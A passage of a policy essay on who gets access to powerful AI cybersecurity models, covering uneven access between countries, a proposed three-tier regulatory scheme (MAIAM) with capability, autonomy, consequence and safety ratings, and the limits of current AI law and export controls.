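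Countries with no large AI developer depend on decisions made elsewhere. All eleven of Anthropic's named launch partners for Mythos Preview were American. When access to Mythos 5 resumed, American organisations got it back first, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, asked for "responsible openness" and fair access to computing power and data in his foreword to the February 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues. He was writing about AI in general, two months before Mythos Preview, but his request applies fairly strongly to software security, because a power company in Kenya runs much of the same software as one in Texas and faces some of the same attackers.

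OpenAI says it may add regions later and wants to equip legitimate defenders "large and small". Fixes to common software also reach every country. But neither those fixes nor the prospect of later access helps a government that wants to test its own tax system this year. Developers have reason to be cautious, since they may find it harder to verify an organisation in a country where they have no staff and can't easily sue. A national cybersecurity agency could vouch for local applicants, which would give developers better information and smaller countries some say in who gets access.

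### Letting regulators run the tiers

In September 2026 Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation proposed taking these decisions away from the companies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts AI systems into three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers deliberately limited systems for students and the public. Anyone may use them anonymously, and developers may publish their weights.
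- **AI for Exploration** covers stronger systems for research and business. Users register, and the checks become stricter as the system becomes more capable.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the strongest systems. Only vetted organisations may use them, for approved purposes, and the provider records their use. Nobody may publish the weights.

A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

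*T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)*

A coding model with middling ability would be in the second tier on ability alone. If it can also rent servers and start copies of itself, its autonomy puts it in the third. Calling it an educational product doesn't change this, because a harmless purpose never lowers the tier that the other ratings require.

The proposal also expresses breadth of access as a number, *X*, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously). Access may not exceed a limit that depends on the same four ratings:

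*X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)*

The limit stays the same or falls as a system becomes more capable, autonomous or consequential. Better evidence of safety can raise it. Toh and Jain give no values for *B*, so a regulator would still have to decide how many people may use a particular model.

A more practical difficulty is that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. If a regulator rates the model alone, both belong in the top tier, and the public would lose Fable. If it rates the model together with its safeguards, Fable could go in a lower tier, but the rating would then depend on a filter that Anthropic can change overnight. The second approach is better because it preserves the benefits of tiered access, but the regulator would have to keep testing the filter after release.

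Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is quick but leaves nobody to verify the result. Legislators can set thresholds, which carry authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies each system against published tests. For cooperation between countries, they suggest a standards organisation like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. That comparison is too optimistic, because companies adopt internet standards so that their products work together, whereas a developer that ignores an access tier may win customers from those that respect it.

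They accept that the scheme concentrates powerful AI in fewer hands and that some developers will publish weights regardless. An independent body would still fill a gap in the present programmes, because it could hear appeals and would have no product to sell. But it would need enough experts to judge exploits and jailbreaks within weeks, which is difficult when OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring the same people.

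Current law requires much less. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of models with systemic risk but lets them choose their customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The American government examines new models before release only with the companies' consent. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

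American export controls are the main exception, since they can stop a company from serving foreign customers, including defenders. They give the government no power to make OpenAI or Anthropic grant a defender access.
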